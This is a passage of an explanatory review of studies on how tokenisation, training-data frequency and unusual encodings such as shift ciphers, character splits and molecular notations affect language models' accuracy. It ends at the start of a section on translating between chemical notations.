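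Singh and Strouse also tested other explanations for the improvement. Unusual separators such as # worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the model's familiarity with commas in numbers, which are common in ordinary text, wasn't the reason. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more steps of computation. But adding tokens in other ways, with separators in the left-hand grouping or extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, didn't produce the same improvement.

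GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits itself when the prompt included examples of doing so. When it copied the problem with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as on problems that came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. Digit grouping had a weaker effect on a later version of GPT-4 and a stronger one again on GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. All these models date from 2023. Several others of the time, including Llama 2 and PaLM, used a separate token for every digit, so this kind of misalignment could not occur.

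### The same text in different tokens

Commas change the text as well as the tokens, but in *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the tokens. They replaced each prompt's default tokenisation with either a random finer split or a split into single characters, neither of which occurs in normal training. They tested three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training on examples of requests and good responses, on 20 benchmarks, eleven of them multiple choice. Each model has 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

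| Model | Performance retained, random split | Performance retained, single characters | GSM8K, default split | GSM8K, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 38.1% |

The retained share is the score with the alternative tokenisation divided by the score with the default one, averaged over the benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. Qwen lost little even when its prompt was split into single characters, so a model can understand English text in tokens very different from those it trained on. This ability varies widely between models, and OLMo, which was also the weakest of the three with default tokens, lost almost half its GSM8K score.

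The retained share also makes weak results on multiple-choice tests look better than they are, because guessing earns some points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, splitting the text into single characters reduced OLMo's accuracy from 77.0% to 32.4%. The model kept 42% of its score but only about 14% of its margin over guessing. Correcting for guessing hardly changes the result for Qwen, whose accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.8%, leaving it with 96% of its margin.

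Performance generally fell as the splits became finer. Models performed better when they wrote a free-form answer than when they picked an option directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their answers in default tokens even after an oddly split prompt, so they soon have some normally split text to continue from.

An alternative tokenisation improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on four tasks. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected separate letters or better-aligned digits to help the model. The arithmetic task used ten-digit numbers, with digits grouped from the right instead of the left. The other three split the text into single characters. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

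| Task | Default split | Alternative split | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract large numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | 53% |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 46% |
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 21% |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | 15% |

The arithmetic result confirms the earlier finding without relying on commas. The characters were identical, and regrouping the digits into different tokens removed more than half the errors. Letter counting improved much less. The model still miscounted in about a quarter of cases when every letter had its own token, so letters hidden inside longer tokens explain only a minority of its mistakes.

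Splitting text into single characters can make even letter tasks harder. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation that was among the 20 in the main comparison, splitting the prompts this way lowered the scores of all three models. Llama's fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. Any benefit from separating the letters was evidently smaller than the harm from putting the whole prompt in an unfamiliar form.

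### Models without instruction tuning

Pretrained-only models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, failed on the same inputs. When given a request split into single characters, the pretrained-only versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At most 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on written requests and responses.

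The pretrained models seem to have understood words split into unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues asked both versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat such a word, the pretrained model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model a misspelled word in default tokens next to the correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The pretrained model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned one 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because both treated the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes.

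Differences in training may explain why only the pretrained model produced nonsense. A pretrained model predicts how a text will continue, and a text full of typing errors will most likely continue with more of them. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the request is badly written.

To find out which part of fine-tuning matters, the researchers trained a small Llama model several times, changing one thing each time. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words it wrote in response to character-level prompts were on the list of common words. Without the markers that separate request from response, the figure was 7%. Keeping the markers but replacing the requests and responses with two halves of a continuous text gave 18%. The high rate therefore depended on both real exchanges and a clear boundary between the two sides.

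In tests of unusual encodings, a pretrained model may understand the input and still produce gibberish, so researchers should test understanding separately before they attribute the failure to tokenisation.

### Word recovery

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a word is split into pieces a model has never seen combined, the model can still understand it by rebuilding the original tokens internally. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. If the model rebuilds "natural" from seven separate letters, a hidden state at one of those letters should resemble the list of numbers that the model normally looks up for the token "natural".

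The researchers split questions into single characters and compared the hidden state at each character with the lists for all the tokens in the vocabulary. They kept the five closest matches at each position. If $T$ is the set of default tokens in the question and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all matches at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|},$$

the share of the original tokens that appear among the matches. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the tokens have reappeared by that layer. The table gives each model's range over four question-answering benchmarks.

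| Model | Points of accuracy lost with single characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so a model's highest recovery score doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses. When the recovery happens may matter more. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within a family of models, stronger recovery in early layers went with smaller losses, and both improved with size. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, splitting text into single characters lowered accuracy by 24.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 2.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter one.

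A recovered word might still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Yang and colleagues erased it. At each character position $j$ belonging to a token $t$, they replaced the hidden state $h_j$ with

$$h_j - \langle h_j, w_t \rangle\, w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the list of numbers with which the model scores $t$ as a possible next token. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how strongly $h_j$ points in the direction of $w_t$. If $w_t$ has length 1, the subtraction removes exactly that part and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Accuracy dropped substantially when the erasure began in the early layers and hardly changed when it began late. This fits the idea that the model uses the recovered words early on and no longer needs them afterwards.

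In the second intervention, the researchers blocked word assembly by switching off attention among characters of the same original token, leaving all other connections in place. Accuracy again fell most when the blocking began early. Blocking only the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores, which links this attention to the rebuilding of the word.

Together, the two interventions are good evidence that recovery contributes to the answers. They don't measure precisely how much it contributes, because in the accuracy tests both ran from the chosen layer through the last. Starting earlier therefore altered more layers, which may explain some of the larger drop in accuracy.

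Word recovery may also explain why splitting text into separate letters helps so little with many tasks. A model that turns the letters back into familiar tokens has undone much of the change before it works on the question. Recovery works less well for some long words. Qwen scored 0.86 for tokens of two characters but 0.39 for tokens of five or more.

### Robustness in 27 languages

Most of this evidence comes from English, which makes up much of the text used to train tokenisers and models. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests of three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. The six tasks included mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table shows the average loss relative to each model's score with default tokens.

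| Model | Average score, default split | Relative loss, random split | Relative loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss here is about twice as large as its loss on single characters in English, where it retained 79.4% of its performance, though the benchmarks also differ. On a multilingual set of science questions, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its accuracy in English, even with very fine splits, but lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. The ranking of models also depends on how the text is split. Gemma lost slightly less than Qwen with random splits but more with single characters.

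The tasks most affected also vary. With random splits, Llama and Qwen lost more on average on the two short-answer tasks than on the multiple-choice ones, the reverse of the pattern in *Broken Tokens?*. When text was split into single characters, Gemma's largest losses, about 27%, were on two multiple-choice tasks.

Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive to alternative splits in languages whose words average more tokens in the default tokenisation. The same relationship held among individual questions in English, even after accounting for whether the model answered correctly with default tokens. Most of the losses remained when they used only alternative splits within 5% of the default length, so longer input isn't the main cause.

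Frequency could still be the cause, since a language with little training text tends to get fewer tokens of its own and also gives models less practice. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study can't separate these influences. They also had to leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's default tokenisation already splits them almost into single characters.

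Training on varied tokenisations helps a little. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using up to 30 copies of each question with different tokenisations. Accuracy across all the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with default tokens and from 66.0% to 69.2% with single characters. The relative loss with single characters barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.5%, although they present the training as a remedy for sensitivity to tokenisation. Training on 30 copies that all used the default tokenisation achieved most of the same gain, which suggests that the model mainly became better at answering the questions.

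### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models receive text as a sequence of bytes instead of subword tokens. In plain English text, each byte is one character. If subword tokens cause the errors on letter tasks, byte-level models should not make those errors.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models of the same sizes on roughly the same amount of text. On CUTE, the byte models scored above 99% at every size, while the subword models' scores rose from 69.9% with 200 million parameters to 80.8% with 3 billion. Extra computation can't easily explain the byte models' advantage. They do more computation on the same text because their sequences are about four times as long, but the smallest byte model beat the largest subword model, which has 15 times as many parameters and so probably used more computation in training.

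The advantage doesn't extend to language in general. At equal training computation, the subword models in this study always predicted text better. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) also matched computation, but reports that among models that predict text from left to right, the two types became about equally efficient as training increased. Neither comparison shows a large overall penalty for using subword tokens.

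Byte input alone doesn't guarantee skill with letters. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that three earlier byte-level models scored only 50.8% to 54.2% on CUTE, below the 56.9% scored by Olmo 3 7B, a subword model from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper suggests that Olmo had trained on more text and had learned spelling that way. Converting Olmo into a byte-level model, Bolmo, raised its CUTE score to 78.6% but lowered its average on mathematics tests from 55.3% to 48.9%. Bolmo's training also included exercises resembling CUTE, though it still scored higher than Olmo when Olmo received the same additional data. The much higher CUTE scores in *Byte Language Models*, even for tiny subword models, suggest that the two studies ran the test under different conditions, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

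The design of a byte-level model also matters. Bolmo combines bytes into larger groups before most of its processing. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) finds that models that keep every byte separate throughout do better than such designs at character-level tasks. It also reports that existing subword models are unusually good at manipulating Amharic letters. This may be because their tokenisers usually have no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models process it byte by byte.

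### Which errors tokenisation explains

The strongest evidence that tokenisation causes errors comes from long addition, where regrouping the digits prevents many errors even though the rest of the text is unchanged. Tokenisation also explains some errors in finding and counting letters. Models trained on separate characters from the start, such as byte-level models, can avoid most of these errors. Tokenisation doesn't explain why a model answers "1" for every word, or why a model that knows the letters of "wheat" can't reverse them.

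Unfamiliar splits cause a different kind of error, in which the tokens contain all the information but the model has little practice in combining them. The effect is small for a capable model reading English, since Qwen-2.5-7B lost only about a tenth of its performance when every word was split into single characters. Ciphered text also breaks into small fragments, so if such a model loses much more performance on a cipher, fragmentation alone probably explains only a modest part of the loss. The comparison is imperfect, though, because split English still contains words that the model can recover, whereas the fragments of a ciphered sentence don't form any word in its vocabulary until the model has deciphered them.

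## Do models do worse on encodings that are rare in their training data?

To separate the effect of frequency from that of tokenisation, researchers have to estimate how often items occur in the training text, then compare common and rare items that are otherwise alike. The early studies used numbers, whose occurrences are easy to count.

### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each integer of fewer than seven digits occurred in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, and how often two terms, such as "24" and "hours", occurred within five words of each other. They tested three models that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained on this collection. The largest, GPT-J-6B, had 6 billion parameters. The first number in each problem was always among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, so even the "rare" ones had occurred on the order of a million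 times or more.

Two of the eleven tasks were plain addition and multiplication. Two others replaced the operator with the symbol #, so the model had to infer the operation from examples. The remaining seven converted one unit of time into another. The table gives results for GPT-J-6B with 16 worked examples in the prompt. The gap, Δ, is the difference in performance between the most and least frequent tenths of the terms.

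| Task | Average accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition, operator hidden | 26.2% | 38.5 |
| Multiplication, operator hidden | 11.0% | 39.6 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 100.0% | 0.0 |

For the two conversions, frequency means how often the number appears together with the unit. In multiplication, the model solved most problems with the most common numbers and few with the rarest. With two worked examples, accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between multiplying 23 and multiplying 24.

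The gap in the last row has to be zero because the model answered every question correctly. With two worked examples, accuracy on the same task was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model generalised here because the rule, appending a zero, is so simple. If they are right, frequency matters mainly until a model can apply the rule reliably.

The gap for multiplication rose to 82.6 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number occurred near the correct answer. This could mean the model remembers particular products, but it could also be because numbers that often occur together, such as 12 and 24, tend to belong to easy problems. The researchers say they make no causal claim.

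### Larger models and later stages of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, examined when the gap appears during training, which the finished models could not show. They trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each during training. For every copy they tested, they counted how often each number had occurred in the text the model had processed by then. The table shows the gap for multiplication with four worked examples.

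| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gaps on the left are small because models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got any arithmetic right, whether the numbers were common or rare, so they don't show robustness. The larger models learned to multiply common numbers first, which means the gap can grow as models get better at multiplication.

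Biderman and colleagues describe an abrupt change after 65,000 steps, with no correlation between frequency and accuracy before then. Their figures for multiplication look more gradual, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model already had a gap of 33.6 points at step 39,000.

If a model also became highly accurate on the rare numbers, the gap should close again, as it did for decades and years. None of the Pythia models became that accurate at multiplication.

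### Common and rare ciphers

Shift ciphers vary less in difficulty than numbers do, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of frequency. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. Every shift preserves the length of the text and turns most English words into meaningless strings, so a tokeniser probably splits the encoded text to a similar degree whichever shift is used. But people use some shifts much more often than others. Online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar's shift of 3 appears in many explanations of ciphers.

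McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used shift ciphers to test three predictions about systems trained to predict the next word:

- They do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.
- They do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- They sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this matters less.

The researchers searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found that the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary news sentences at each shift. The prompt named the shift and included an example.

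| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | about 50% |
| Any other | 0% | below 3% |

Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 managed shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. Poor spelling probably doesn't explain it either, because both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Frequency only partly explains the results, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that shifts of 1 and 3 occur more in texts that explain how ciphers work, and that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4 does.

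Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. "Boar Etruscan" is an invented variant of Pig Latin that ends words in -uv instead of -ay.

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rarer or comparable task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Put words in alphabetical order | 80% | Put words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
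| Write in Pig Latin | 39% | Write in Boar Etruscan | 13% |
| Put numbers in ascending order | 82% | Put numbers in descending order | 80% |

The last row is a control. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. Reversing the order made a large difference only where the frequencies differed.

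These tests mostly did not ask the model to work step by step. They show that one task was harder than another, and the researchers are careful not to claim that the models could never do the harder one.

### Why probable answers are easier

GPT-4 decoded ciphers less accurately when the answer was an unlikely sentence, even though a cipher has only one correct answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this with three sets of texts. The first consisted of real news sentences. For the second, they replaced some words with grammatical but unlikely ones of the same length, counted in either letters or tokens. For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, leaving only the first and last in place. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the real sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put reversed sentences back in order, its accuracy was 97% on the real sentences and 53% on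 the shuffled ones.

Bayes' rule explains why this could happen. Let $x$ be the ciphertext and $y$ a possible decoding. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one comes out ahead:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the ciphertext. The second, the prior, measures how probable the candidate is as a piece of text before the ciphertext is taken into account. For a right answer $y_R$ and a wrong answer $y_W$, dividing one expression by the other gives

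$$\frac{P(y_R \mid x)}{P(y_W \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y_R)}{P(x \mid y_W)} \times \frac{P(y_R)}{P(y_W)}.$$

The prior probability of an answer affects the outcome only when a model decodes the cipher imperfectly, because a perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero. If a wrong answer is 100 times as probable as the right one before the model sees the ciphertext, the ciphertext has to favour the right answer by more than 100 to 1 for the right answer to come out as more probable.

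One of the researchers' test sentences asked about building a bridge "of their owl". GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose that "own" is 100 times as probable as "owl" in this position. The two words differ in one letter, so only the last letter of the ciphertext, y, can decide between them. Suppose also that the model gives probability $r$ to the correct cipher letter and spreads the rest evenly over the other 25. The evidence then favours "owl" by a factor of $r / \frac{1-r}{25}$, and the odds of "owl" against "own" are

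$$\frac{25r}{1-r} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{r}{4(1-r)}.$$

| Probability given to the correct cipher letter | Evidence for "owl" | Resulting probability of "owl" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/26 (no knowledge of the cipher) | 1 to 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 25 to 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 to 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 475 to 1 | 83% |
| 99% | 2,475 to 1 | 96% |

A model that knows three quarters of the mapping would thus still prefer the wrong word. If the two words differed in two letters, the evidence from each letter would multiply. Even with a probability of only 50% on each correct letter, the combined evidence would favour the right word by 625 to 1, giving it a probability of 86%. Errors should therefore tend to be common words that differ only slightly from the right one.

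McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their real sentences to an unlikely word at most two letter edits away. When decoding the altered sentences, both models gave the original, more probable word more often than the unlikely one. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

The calculation also connects the two effects of frequency, because a rare cipher means a low $r$, and a low $r$ makes the output depend more on the prior. A model that knew nothing about the cipher should output whatever text has the highest prior probability. GPT-4 came close to this with a shift of 10, where its answers included the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy and the sentence about the quick brown fox. Its answers at that shift were on average 68 edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

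The prior depends on the whole prompt, including the instructions. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", presumably because the prompt was about ciphers. McCoy and colleagues argue that any system good at predicting text should behave roughly as if it computed a prior and a likelihood, but they don't claim that a model actually does so.

### Reading a rare encoding and writing it

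Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because two shifts of 13 add up to the whole alphabet. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the real sentences and encoded 21% of them. The Bayesian argument predicts this difference, because decoding produces English while encoding produces strings that are improbable as text. It also suggests that models will usually write a rare notation less accurately than they read it.

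The probability of the input had weaker effects. Accuracy at encoding fell from 21% for real sentences to 11% for shuffled ones, but GPT-4 showed little or no effect in most other tasks. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most often online and 23% for those mentioned least. A model that knows a cipher's procedure can work out an unfamiliar ciphertext, but it has to recall a birthday because no rule derives one from a name. Similarly, a model can't work out a drug's structure from its everyday name.

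Telling a model the letter substitutions it doesn't know helps only partly. In the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a standard keyboard, GPT-4 encoded no sentences correctly, even when the prompt demonstrated the steps. When the prompt listed the substitution for every letter, accuracy rose to 12%, and the typical number of wrong characters per sentence fell from 18 to 4. Missing knowledge therefore caused most of the character errors, but GPT-4 still applied the list unreliably.

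### How much reasoning models improve

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024, on a selection of the same tasks. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For instance, o1 was correct 100% of the time when joining the first letters of words, the common task, and 99.9% of the time when joining the second letters, the rare one.

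Output probability still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The gap was 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. Compared with GPT-4, o1 made about a sixth as many errors on probable answers and about three fifths as many on improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder because scores near 100% can hide a remaining weakness. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did about equally well at shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a probable sentence, but better at 13 when the answer was improbable. The Bayesian argument also predicts the cipher result, because weak knowledge of a cipher is enough when the prior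 already favours the right answer.

o1 also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and shift cipher tasks than on the common ones, even where accuracy was the same. OpenAI hid the reasoning itself but reported the token counts. A rare encoding can thus take more time and money without lowering the score. On the other three pairs of tasks, token use was almost identical.

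McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The reasoning is itself generated text, so it may drift towards probable words, and the system may also favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They suggest that components that don't rely on probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code, could help.

### Inferring the cipher from examples

In the tests above, the prompt told the model which cipher to use. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead shows each model three pairs of plain and enciphered text and asks it to decode a fourth enciphered text. It applies nine ciphers to 262 texts, such as a sentence with a passport number, and counts an answer as correct only if every character matches. The table shows five of the 18 models and five of the ciphers.

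| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Polybius | Reversal | Vigenère | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 26.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.9% | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 14.9% | 2.3% | 28.5% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 58.8% | 44.3% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 25.9% |
| o1 | 59.9% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 14.9% | 7.3% | 40.6% |

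Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Polybius replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid, and Vigenère changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword. The last two models in the table are reasoning models.

Frequency alone does not explain these scores. Rot-13 is probably the most common of the five ciphers online, and it was the easiest for four of the models, but o1 scored about 20 points higher on Atbash and Polybius than on Rot-13. o1 and R1 rarely managed reversal, even though it is simple to describe. Reversal requires the exact order of the letters inside each token, so tokenisation may be part of the problem, but Claude's score of 63.9% shows that a model can overcome it. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, but R1 did much better than V3 on the three simple substitution ciphers and worse on reversal.

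Naming the cipher in the prompt raised R1's score by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, but Claude's by only 5.3. Much of the two reasoning models' difficulty was evidently in identifying the rule rather than applying it. A model that fails on any rare notation because it doesn't recognise the format may still be able to use it once the prompt describes it.

The models favoured probable text here too. Li and colleagues noticed that models often replaced a word with a synonym, apparently guessing from context after decoding part of the text. They added noise to the 40 most predictable texts to make context less helpful. Claude's score dropped from 59.2% to 25.1% and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%.

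All these models date from 2024 or January 2025, and systems released since then may do far better. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), another test from that period, used shift ciphers because changing the shift or the text creates a new problem. With a shift of 12 and natural text, GPT-4o got between 0% and 36% of the problems exactly right, depending on the test condition, and Llama-3.1-8B got none right under any condition.

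The problem is harder when the model is given no example pairs and isn't told the language. *Rashid* (2026) enciphers existing languages by replacing each letter with another, to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt. The researchers checked whether a model could undo the cipher. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English, but it often recognised Polish. With word meanings and example sentences in the prompt, its translations scored 36 on a measure of character overlap, compared with 61 for the same languages without the cipher. Most of the 36 points came from the supplied meanings. Under the Bayesian argument, we would expect a model to guess English when the evidence is hard to use, because English is the most common language in most training data.

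### Rare, long or simply harder?

Many rare encodings are also longer than common ones, and length alone can lower a score. If a model gets each character right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a text of $n$ characters entirely right with probability

$$p^n.$$

At $p = 99.5\%$, a 70-character text has no errors 70% of the time, and a 182-character text has none 40% of the time. The short and long texts in *CipherBank* averaged about those lengths. From the short texts to the long ones, o1's score fell from 47.6% to 34.4%, while Claude's fell only from 48.7% to 47.9%. The effect of length varies between models, so researchers can't remove it with a single standard correction.

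Difficulty is harder to control than length. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has 80 programming problems in each of five obscure languages. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories for Python as for these languages, depending on the language. When developers keep their training data secret, repository counts are a reasonable substitute for how often a language appears in it. But one of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and even simple programs in it are long and hard to follow. An experienced programmer would also do worse in Brainfuck than in Python, so a model's low score in it wouldn't isolate the effect of rarity.

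Comparing two versions of a task is more convincing when both need the same steps. Shift ciphers come close, as do tasks from a study by Wu and colleagues, which McCoy and colleagues describe. In one, a model had to work out what a Python program would do if Python counted list positions from one instead of zero. The program's text and tokens can stay the same, and only the convention becomes unfamiliar. Models did reliably worse on these altered tasks. This rules out tokenisation as the main cause, but the tasks also require a model to suppress a habit, which a merely new notation does not.

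Researchers can also vary frequency by swapping a drug's brand and generic names. Lipitor and atorvastatin are the same medicine, so a question about its use has the same answer under either name, and researchers can count how often each name appears in a corpus. But the names also have different tokens, and the ending *-statin* indicates the type of drug, while "Lipitor" does not. If a model did better with the generic name, the cause could be this clue rather than greater exposure. Drugs whose generic names lack an informative ending would make a cleaner comparison, especially if the brand name is more common for some of them and the generic name for others.

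The most direct way to establish cause is to change the training data. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training for models of four sizes, replacing masculine pronouns in the text with feminine ones. All four models became less likely to match occupations with the stereotypical pronoun, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to prefer the opposite one. Since the rest of the text and its order were unchanged, the altered pronouns must have caused the difference.

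This experiment changed associations between words, which may be easier to change than the ability to read a notation. To run an equivalent test on encodings, researchers could invent several ciphers of equal difficulty, randomly assign each a different number of training examples, and compare the resulting accuracies. Random assignment would break the usual link between how common an encoding is and how easy it is to use.

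## Which molecular notations do language models handle best?

The best notation depends on the task. Language models answer most questions about structure more accurately when the notation makes the relevant facts explicit, as MolJSON and CML do by listing atoms and bonds. They match molecules to written descriptions most accurately when given IUPAC names. The ranking changes again when models have to write a notation instead of reading it.

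Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in 2026. Runcie and colleagues, who designed MolJSON, wrote 78,045 questions to test six notations on three sizes of GPT-5. They also tested a small subset on Claude Haiku 4.5. Raja and colleagues built the MolRepBench benchmark to compare nine notations on eight tasks.

### Counting the bonds between two atoms

Runcie and colleagues tested reading alone by asking models how many bonds lie on the shortest path between two halogen atoms, such as fluorine and chlorine. Each of the 2,919 molecules contained exactly two halogen atoms, between 2 and 18 bonds apart.

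SMILES can place two bonded atoms far apart in the string. In 1-chloro-2-fluorobenzene, the two halogens are attached to neighbouring carbons of a benzene ring, so they are 3 bonds apart. Its SMILES string can be `Fc1ccccc1Cl`. Counting bonds along the string passes through all six ring carbons and gives 7. To get 3, a reader has to notice that the two `1`s mark a bond between the first and last ring carbons. The numbers 1 and 2 in the IUPAC name show that the carbons are neighbours, and MolJSON lists the bond between them like any other.

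The table gives accuracy, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Model | MolJSON | SMILES | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% (1,021) | 92.2% (1,854) | 82.7% (1,587) |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% (615) | 53.3% (1,263) | 63.4% (881) |
| GPT-5-nano | 67.7% (1,150) | 42.9% (1,687) | 42.7% (1,351) |

With SMILES, GPT-5 wrote 1.8 times as many tokens as with MolJSON and still made about five times as many errors. This fits the idea that the model has to rebuild the molecule's graph from the string before it can search for a path. The token counts exclude the prompt, which is much longer in MolJSON than in SMILES, so the saving in total tokens is smaller.

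GPT-5 scored low on IUPAC names almost entirely because of fused rings, which are rings that share a bond. On molecules without fused rings, it scored 96.9% with names and 94.8% with SMILES. On molecules with them, it scored 66.2% with names and 89.3% with SMILES. With MolJSON, it scored 98.5% on both groups. Fused rings occurred in 46% of the test molecules. At these rates, names would beat SMILES in any collection where fewer than about 8% of the molecules have fused rings, so the overall ranking of the two depends on the choice of molecules.

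### Writing is harder than reading

The translation task combines both skills. Runcie and colleagues gave the models 9,201 molecules with up to three rings and 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms. GPT-5 had to convert each one between three notations.

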